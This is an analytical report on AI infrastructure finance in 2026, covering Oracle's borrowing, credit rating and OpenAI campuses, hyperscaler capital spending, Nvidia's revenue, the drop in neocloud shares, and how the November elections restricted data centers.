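Neither quarterly release gives the number of people who lost their jobs. TD Cowen's figure of 30,000 was an estimate made before the cuts.

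Judging by its accounts, Oracle appears to have saved less than that estimate implies. Its spending on sales, research, services and administration was about $390 million lower in the summer quarter than a year before, which is nearly $1.6 billion a year. At $200,000 a job, that equals roughly 8,000 jobs. This is a very crude guide, because pay rises and new hires would hide some of the savings, and other cuts would appear under the cost of running the cloud business. Many of the jobs may also have cost less than $200,000. A year of savings at $1.6 billion would pay for about five days of capital expenditure at the summer's rate.

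### A limit that lasted five days

Oracle held an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October, where it tried to explain when its borrowing would end. Hilary Maxson, by then its finance chief, said that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had generally expected it to be negative that year, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Maxson also said that Oracle would raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030.

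The following Monday, 2 November, Oracle priced share and bond sales for the full $20 billion. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* that the speed of the sales raised new questions about how urgently Oracle needed the cash.

The sale did not break the October promise, but it did contradict two earlier statements about debt.

| Date in 2026 | What Oracle said | What it did |
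|---|---|---|
| 1 February | It would sell bonds once during the calendar year | Sold $25 billion in February and $10 billion in November |
| 10 June | It did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026 | Issued debt in November |
| 28 October | It would raise at most $20 billion more through fiscal 2030 | Raised all of it within a week |

The total was expected. In June, Oracle had said it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, half of it from the shares it sold that summer, which left another $20 billion to raise by the end of May. But Oracle could have kept its word on debt by waiting until January, and it lost some credibility by borrowing sooner.

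Oracle may have worried that borrowing would become even more expensive. By October, long-term Treasury yields had reached their highest level in two decades, and inflation was persistent. Oracle may also have wanted to show quickly that it had the money, having promised not to ask for more. Or it may have expected to need the cash soon, though its balance sheet gives little support for this, since it had $37 billion in cash and securities at the end of August.

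The bonds carry an average interest rate of 7.8%. Oracle was paying roughly 4.5% on its existing debt, judging by the interest expense in its latest quarter. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026) lists five series, from 7% on notes due in 2029 to 8.65% on notes due in 2046. Together they will cost Oracle about $777 million a year in interest.

Higher rates across the economy explain only part of the difference. The notes due in 2037 pay 8%, about three percentage points more than 10-year Treasury bonds yielded at the end of October. In March, the developer Applied Digital had sold five-year bonds at about 7.2% for a data center leased to Oracle. In November, Oracle itself had to pay 7.45% to borrow for about the same length of time.

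The limit on fundraising has large gaps. It doesn't cover refinancing, and Oracle can still use customer prepayments and credit from its suppliers. Its landlords can also keep borrowing to construct buildings for it. But if Oracle keeps the promise, it can't sell more shares or increase its bond debt to cover a shortfall before June 2030.

Oracle therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's payments. At an average of $60 billion a year, they would supply more than a quarter of the $225 billion in revenue that Oracle (2026) targets for fiscal 2030. If OpenAI paid half that amount, Oracle would lose $30 billion a year in revenue, as much as the free cash flow it expects for fiscal 2029. It would spend somewhat less on electricity and could rent the chips to other customers, but it would still owe its own rent and interest.

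### The share price

Oracle's shares rose by more than half in the three months after the Abilene story, then lost all of that gain and more.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | $152.96 | Bloomberg's story on Abilene |
| 1 June | reportedly near $248 | High for the period |
| 10 June | down 8.9% after hours | Oracle forecasts up to $95 billion of capital expenditure |
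| 27 October | about $130 | Day before the investor day |
| 28 October | up 10.7% | Cash flow targets and the limit on fundraising |
| 30 October | $130.67 | Last close before the sale |
| 2 November | $119.22 | Oracle prices the shares and bonds |
| 25 November | about $109 | Latest available price |

The rise started with the March results, which eased some of the worry about who would pay for the chips. Oracle published no further results before 1 June, so most of the rise probably came from other news or greater optimism about AI in general.

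The June fall is easier to explain. Oracle's spending forecast was above Wall Street's estimates and came with a plan to raise nearly $40 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle forecasts 95 bn in capex for FY27*. Investors had rewarded Oracle a year earlier for announcing huge contracts, but now they worried about having to help pay for that growth.

The October targets briefly lifted Oracle's shares. But the shares had lost most of that gain by the Friday, before Oracle set the terms of the sale, and fell another 8.8% on the Monday. 凤凰网's *甲骨文为AI扩张筹资200亿美元，股价却跌近9%* (2026) put their loss for the year at about 39%.

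Selling 86.2 million new shares reduced existing shareholders' stake in Oracle by only about 3%. The low price was probably a bigger shock. It was 11.2% below Friday's close, which suggested that Oracle could not easily raise $10 billion at the market price. The stock rose 6% the next morning, which *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) attributed to relief that the fundraising was over.

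By 25 November, Oracle's shares were about 6% below the offer price, according to Prior (2026). They had lost 29% of their value since the day of the Abilene story and two-thirds since their peak in September 2025.

### One notch above junk

In March, Moody's rating for Oracle was two notches above junk, with a negative outlook. By July, Oracle's credit rating had reportedly fallen to one notch above junk, so another downgrade would end its investment-grade status.

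This helps explain why Oracle sold so many shares at poor prices. It raised $30 billion from ordinary shares between June and November, and only $10 billion from new bonds. That choice hurt shareholders and benefited bondholders. At the investor day, Oracle still listed keeping an investment-grade rating among its priorities, along with paying dividends and funding growth.

Judging by its accounts, Oracle does not seem close to default. Its operating income in the summer was 4.7 times its interest bill, about the same as in February, and its debt was lower. That ratio does not include the rent on leases that have not started or the chance that OpenAI pays late, both of which rating agencies also have to consider.

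### How long do the chips keep their value?

Oracle's finances also depend on how much it can earn from its chips after their first contract ends. OpenAI's agreement runs for five years, and Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years. If customers will still pay well to rent four-year-old chips, Oracle can earn extra from hardware it has already paid for. If not, it has to buy new chips, probably before it has repaid all the debt on the old ones.

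In 2026, Microsoft reportedly decided not to renew a rental of older Oracle chips from 2023, but Oracle claimed that customers were renewing contracts for its four-year-old chips at a 20% premium.

Microsoft no longer wanted these chips on the terms available, but that doesn't establish what they are worth, because Microsoft may have had newer chips of its own or wanted to stop paying Oracle's profit margin. The price the next customer pays would be much better evidence. Microsoft's departure would matter little if Oracle rented the chips out again at the old price, but having to halve the rent would support Michael Burry's argument that technology companies are writing off their chips too slowly.

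Oracle's claim covers only customers who chose to renew, and they are the ones who value the chips most. Customers who left, like Microsoft, don't lower the average. The claim would be strong evidence against Burry if it applied to all of Oracle's old chips, because a chip that rents for 20% more after four years has not lost any of its earning power.

The share of customers who renew therefore matters as much as the premium. Suppose Oracle has to halve the rent on every chip that a customer gives up. If 90% of customers renew at a 20% premium, the average rent on old chips rises by 13%. If only 30% renew at that premium, the average falls by 29%, and Oracle's statement would still be true.

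The premium may also reflect the shortage of data centers more than the value of the chips themselves. An old chip that is already installed, with power and cooling, can be worth more than a new one in a warehouse. Oracle and its competitors are building many more data centers, and once those open, renting out old chips could become much harder. Chips that are four years old in 2026 also date from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer of them. Oracle will have hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips at Abilene alone when OpenAI's contract ends, and it is much less certain that Oracle could rent them all out again at a premium.

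### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is one of the five sites they announced with SoftBank in September 2025. By September 2026, the project was in trouble because its natural gas pipeline was late. That month, Oracle sent the developer the force majeure notice that Wheatley reported.

Oracle had said in June that it was building data centers to run on fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Without the gas, Oracle won't be able to switch on the computers, even if the developer finishes the buildings on time.

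A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contractual duty, or gives it more time, when an event outside its control interferes. In the notice, the company formally claims that this has happened. The other party can dispute the claim, and the company normally has to show that the event fits the clause, that it caused the problem, and that the company took reasonable steps to limit the delay. Higher costs or weaker demand don't usually qualify.

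The notice leaves the lease in force and usually pauses or postpones the affected duties until the obstacle is gone, although many contracts let one or both parties leave if the delay goes on long enough. A tenant like Oracle would benefit most from postponing the date when it has to start paying rent on a building without electricity. Whether the notice does this depends on the wording of the lease.

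A company that wants the site but doesn't want to pay for someone else's delay would likely send such a notice. A company that wanted to leave, as Dean Baker suspected Oracle did, might send one too. If Oracle takes the buildings once the gas arrives, that should show the notice was a precaution, but if it finds another reason to wait, Baker's explanation will look much stronger.

The delay could cause a second problem for Oracle, because it has promised the computing power to OpenAI. An excuse under another contract does not automatically apply to Oracle's contract with OpenAI. Oracle would need similar protection there, or capacity elsewhere to cover the shortfall.

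### The 4.5 GW agreement, site by site

The agreement was still in force in early December 2026, and Oracle had planned at least four campuses for it. These were in addition to the first Abilene campus, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September.

| Campus | Position |
|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | First building due in the second half of 2026, last two due for completion in April and May 2028 |
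| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Under construction since early 2026, first building expected in 2027 |
| Near Detroit, Michigan | Financed after Blue Owl declined, probable replacement for the Abilene expansion |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Gas pipeline late, force majeure notice sent in September 2026 |

Oracle seems to have planned more capacity than it needs. In April, Epoch AI counted over 9 GW at seven American Stargate sites. Excluding Abilene and SoftBank's two sites leaves a little over 6 GW at these four. Zitron puts all of Oracle's OpenAI capacity at 7.1 GW, or 5.9 GW without Abilene. If New Mexico accounts for about a quarter of that, Oracle could lose the whole site and still have roughly 4.5 GW at the other three. The totals may mix computing power with total power, so the margin could be smaller.

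Spare capacity at the other campuses would not help OpenAI in 2027 if they were still under construction, so speed is the harder part of the agreement. Oracle told investors in October that it planned to add 7 GW for all its customers and have more than 10 GW by the end of May 2028. That means adding about 1 GW every quarter from September 2026. The most it has delivered in a quarter so far is 850 MW, in the summer of 2026, nearly three times the spring total. In June, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had said the summer total would approach 1 GW.

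Oracle's summer deliveries show that it can build quickly at several sites at once. It delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers between the start of June and 10 September. Abilene received 131,000 from June to August, so more than half must have gone elsewhere, though some of those were probably for customers other than OpenAI.

OpenAI will probably not have all of its 4.5 GW by May 2028, even without further trouble in New Mexico. The last two buildings in Shackelford County would not be fully operational until October and November 2028, by Epoch AI's usual method.

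A delay like this would hurt Oracle more than its landlords, who can usually charge rent once a building is ready. At the agreement's average price, 1 GW brings in about $13 billion a year, so opening each gigawatt three months late would postpone more than $3 billion of Oracle's revenue.

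## Did AI spending fall after March 2026?

AI spending kept rising after March 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is at least $55 billion more than Dubach had estimated two days after the Abilene story. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year. But investors turned against some heavily indebted AI companies in the autumn, and in November American voters elected several governors who had promised to restrict data centers.

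### The four largest spenders

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the four companies' forecasts for the year and their actual spending from July to September. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October | Spent July–September | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | +118% |
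| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | +114% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 175 | 170 | about 45 | about +30% |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | over 210 | +84% |

Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, and its quarterly spending is what remains of the total after subtracting the other three.

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast in October. It cut the forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity, so it will probably spend the money later.

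Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also signaled that they would spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, when spending roughly doubled. Jefferies' warning of a peak in 2026 could therefore still be right about the growth rate, though not about the amount.

Under the October forecasts, spending could level off in the last quarter. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. But Alphabet and Meta would both have to increase their spending sharply to reach their forecasts. The total may look flat partly because Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's count for the third quarter seems to include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases.

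### What the totals include

Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses. The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are therefore paying for most of the construction, and Meta will pay them rent.

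Other estimates define spending differently. In July, the data firm FactSet estimated the hyperscalers' 2026 spending at about $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

Higher prices also account for some of the increase. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that demand from data centers had driven up the price of memory chips and other supplies. A company that pays twice as much for the same memory reports more capital expenditure without getting more computing power.

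Construction has grown more slowly than spending. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the real estate firm CBRE counted a record 7,481 MW under construction in eight major North American markets in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. CBRE's count probably misses remote campuses like Abilene, where much of the growth is happening. Spending can also rise quickly as companies buy chips for buildings they started earlier.

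Capital expenditure is also slow to fall. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its forecast spending for the year. The spending totals show that the Abilene news did not start a decline in 2026, but they are weak evidence about spending in 2028.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Some of this revenue is already counted in the capital expenditure above, because the four companies are among Nvidia's largest customers.

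Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, and all other buyers, including neoclouds and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70% in a year, while sales to the other buyers nearly tripled, raising their share of data center sales from about 31% to 44%.

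Nvidia therefore depended less on a few giant companies and more on customers that have to borrow to buy its chips. If lenders stopped financing neoclouds, Nvidia's sales could fall even if Microsoft and Amazon kept buying.

Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, an increase of 12%, but that quarter has an extra week. With the usual 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, an increase of only 4%, compared with 20% in the latest quarter. Nvidia evidently does not expect this slowdown to last, because it forecast revenue growth of about 75% for its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it will lose a lot of money if the forecast is wrong.

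Chip sales don't show that anyone is using the chips. A customer may have to store them until a building has power, and Nvidia counts the revenue either way.

### How much does the buildout add to the economy?

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare actual investment with its trend from 2015 to 2022.

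The effect on GDP is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment was about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which was about 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went to imports, which do not count toward GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in extra American production.

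The stock market had a similar effect, because AI has made shareholders richer and they spend some of their gains. Furman estimated that the buildout and the stock market boom together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. That would hurt but would not cause a recession. The model may underestimate the damage from a crash because it treats rises and falls as roughly symmetrical. In a crash, failing borrowers could also cause losses at banks and private credit funds, which would then lend less to everyone else.

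Data centers may also be crowding out other investment. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, adjusted for costs. Furman argues that AI spending adds demand to an economy already at full employment, which raises interest rates and makes other projects harder to finance.

Furman's estimate covers only extra demand in the economy. It leaves out any gains from workers becoming more productive with AI, which Furman considers debatable and not large so far. Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects on productivity.

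### Will the spending pay?

These totals don't disprove Burry's objection that companies are building too much, since a company can spend a record amount on a bad investment.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. The companies' managers presumably expect that growth, but they could all be wrong.

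Current profits are a poor test because, as at Oracle, most of the cost will reduce profits in later years. Alphabet said about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the quarter went to servers and network equipment, which it generally writes off over six years.

Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it is right, customers will be paying for much of the new capacity. Meta said its Muse AI was very expensive to run and would have to become more than ten times as efficient to be profitable at scale. It expects to reach that efficiency within a year.

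### Projects that companies gave up or delayed

Several companies changed their plans after March, but few of these changes suggest weak demand.

| Decision | Likeliest cause | What happened to the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google set Crusoe aside in Wyoming (June) | Cost or control | Google acquired the site |
| Microsoft declined Nscale's optional 700 MW in Texas | Unclear | Nscale needs another customer |
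| SB Energy postponed a share offering | Finance | No known loss of a customer |
| Oracle sent a force majeure notice in New Mexico (September) | Power | The lease stayed in force |
| Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion (October) | Delay | Probably arrives later |
| A 300 MW project in Hubbard, Ohio, ended after a vote (November) | Politics | Lost, according to the mayor |

The Wyoming case was bad news for Crusoe, but it did not suggest that demand for data centers was falling. Google would have had little reason to buy the site if it expected to need fewer data centers. By buying it, Google could avoid paying a developer's profit and set its own schedule.

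Microsoft's decision not to take 700 MW from Nscale, a British neocloud, is the most plausible sign of weaker demand in the table. The capacity was also in Texas, and it was almost exactly as much as Microsoft had taken at Abilene in March. But Microsoft had only an option on it. Companies buy options because they do not yet know how much capacity they will need, so some go unused even in a boom. Microsoft may also have had doubts about the price or about when the site would be ready. It would help to know whether another company took the capacity on similar terms.

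SB Energy had leased a 10 GW campus to OpenAI in August, so finding a large customer was not its main problem. Companies usually postpone a share offering when they think investors will pay too little. SB Energy can try again later or borrow instead, but a long delay would make the campus harder to finance.

### The fall in neocloud shares

CoreWeave's shares fell 49.9% between 6 October and 6 November, and those of its rival Nebius fell 47.7%, according to *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026). Both companies rent out AI chips that they buy largely with money from lenders and shareholders.

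Thoelcke attributes part of the fall to the midterm elections on 3 November, because investors feared that new state governments would slow construction. However, about two-thirds of CoreWeave's loss between 6 October and 6 November came before both the election and the 30 October sell-off over hyperscalers' spending. Its shares fell 24.5% between 29 October and 6 November, which implies a price of about $61 on 29 October, down from about $92 on 6 October.

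| Date | Share price moves | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | CoreWeave down 11%, Nebius down 9% by midday | Worries about hyperscalers' spending |
| 5 November | CoreWeave among the day's steepest falls | Election results |
| 12 November | CoreWeave down 6.4% | Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia |
| 12–16 November | Nebius down 31% over three trading days | Its quarterly report and spending plans |
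| 24 November | IREN down 15%, CoreWeave 14%, Nebius 13% by midday | Reversal of the previous day's rally |

Investors' worries on 30 October seem exaggerated. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9% as Hyperscaler Spending Jitters* (Moadel, 2026) described investors as asking who would pay if the biggest buyers of computing power pulled back. Microsoft cut $5 billion because it could not get capacity soon enough, and the cut was less than 1% of the four companies' combined forecast.

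Huang's departure had no obvious connection to demand either. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) notes that CoreWeave had rallied the day before on its latest results. But Nvidia is both a shareholder in CoreWeave and its main supplier, so investors had reason to wonder whether a new chief executive would support the company as much.

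CoreWeave's debt was a more serious problem. In the second quarter, the company paid $640 million in interest, while its adjusted operating income was $128 million. Oracle could cover its interest several times over. CoreWeave's debt was also nearly nine times its shareholders' equity, and its free cash flow for the quarter was −$5.7 billion.

Nebius looked safer, with about $8 billion in cash, but it planned to spend more than $3 for every dollar of revenue in 2027 (Phillips, 2026, *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue*). Both companies will need to raise more money from investors before their new data centers can pay for themselves, and low share prices make it harder to raise.

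Debt doesn't explain every fall in share prices. On 24 November, IREN's shares fell the most even though the company was the least indebted of the group (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*). By then, investors may have been selling neoclouds without looking closely at each company.

### The November elections

Voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centers. EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 46 of 47 decided measures as favoring tighter limits, six of them from earlier votes.

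Many of the measures were in Ohio. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, gives these examples:

| Ohio town | Measure | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | Ban on data centers over 25 MW | 79% |
| Trenton | Ban, with a 250 MW Amazon site already under construction | 80% |
| Hubbard | Ban | 76% |
| Perry | Financial guarantees and noise limits for large developers seeking tax breaks | 87% |
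| Grove City | Public vote on any project above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | 55% |

Gioino interpreted the results as setting a price for data centers rather than banning them. That interpretation fits Perry and Grove City, but not Sunbury. Sunbury's measure amounts to a ban for large AI developers, since the first Abilene campus is 48 times the city's limit.

Local votes alone would not greatly reduce the industry's choice of sites, because a developer can usually go to another town. State governments matter more. Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them in Texas and an end to tax breaks for large developers. Amy Acton proposed a moratorium in Ohio that would exempt developers who paid all their utility costs, used union labor and met environmental standards.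 Keisha Lance Bottoms wanted a temporary pause in Georgia.

These promises were part of a national trend. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report that cites the monitoring project Data Center Watch. David Crowley won in Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI are building the Port Washington campus. During the campaign, he came to support a moratorium and the repeal of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

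The new governors take office in January 2027, so it is too early to know how much they will do. They can influence permits and regulation, but they may need their legislatures to approve a full moratorium or repeal a tax break. Democrats won full control of state government in Wisconsin and Michigan, where Oracle has sites, but not in Texas, Ohio or Georgia.

In Texas, which has more data center capacity operating and under construction than any other state, the restrictions began before the election. In August, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centers while regulators audited proposed projects. He later paused new permits too. Hinojosa dismissed these moves as an election stunt, so developers could not count on either party to protect them.

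A pause would affect projects differently depending on how far along they are, with new sites that lack permits at greatest risk. The first Abilene campus was nearly complete by November. Microsoft's campus next door will have its own power plant, so a pause on grid connections would affect it less, but a moratorium that covered unfinished buildings could still delay it.

Investors may have overreacted. On 5 November, Bloomberg editor Eric Weiner said the industry had gone from expecting "astronomical growth" to expecting "incremental" growth because new governors were in place to block it. But none of them had taken office yet, and hyperscalers can also build in other states and countries.

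### OpenAI's response

On 5 November, two days after the vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. The company pledged to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its campuses need. It also promised financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other electricity customers would not pay if a project was late or canceled.

OpenAI said it was already working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is plausible, because a company could hardly write such pledges in two days, and electricity bills had been an issue throughout the campaign. But the election gave OpenAI a good reason to publish them that week.

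The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, so it excludes Abilene and Oracle's other leased sites. It therefore didn't cover most of the capacity OpenAI was waiting for in 2026, though Oracle and the developers may have made similar promises.

Paying for its own electricity would cost OpenAI little compared with what it spends on computing. A 1.2 GW campus running at full power all year would use about 10.5 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $630 million, or 4% of the $16 billion a year that OpenAI would pay Oracle for a campus of that size. If new rules raised the electricity bill by half, the increase would equal about 2% of the Oracle payment. OpenAI can easily afford conditions like Perry's or Acton's, but it could not avoid a ban by paying more.

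### Was demand, finance or permission the tightest limit?

Of the three constraints, demand limited spending the least. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Google and Microsoft had also taken over sites where other companies dropped out. The main doubt is about the quality of this demand, because OpenAI and many smaller customers still rely on investors to pay for some of their computing. Demand could therefore fall quickly if funding became scarce.

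Financing already tightly constrained weaker companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft was in a much better position. It generated more cash than analysts expected in October, while some rivals were turning to capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

The other large companies had less cash left for further spending than before. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's trends had suggested that Alphabet's and Meta's spending would not exceed their operating cash flow until 2027. A single quarter does not establish a trend, and Alphabet's result included a European fine and a large payment for inventory. But the four companies' combined free cash flow over 12 months also fell, to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier.

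If their spending rises to $1 trillion in 2027, their operating cash flow will have to grow by at least $200 billion to cover it. Otherwise they will have to borrow more or use up savings. They can probably do so for a year or two, but if they borrow, they will compete with Oracle and the neoclouds for credit. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) projects that the buildout could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, and warns that more of the money will come from debt structures that hide the risk.

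State refusals of permits or grid connections had stopped few large projects by early December, so they had little effect on spending in 2026. But the need for these approvals was probably the tightest limit on new sites, because even a company with plenty of cash can't build without them. Hyperscalers could pay more for sites that already have both, which would help developers like Crusoe and make it harder for Oracle to compete for space.
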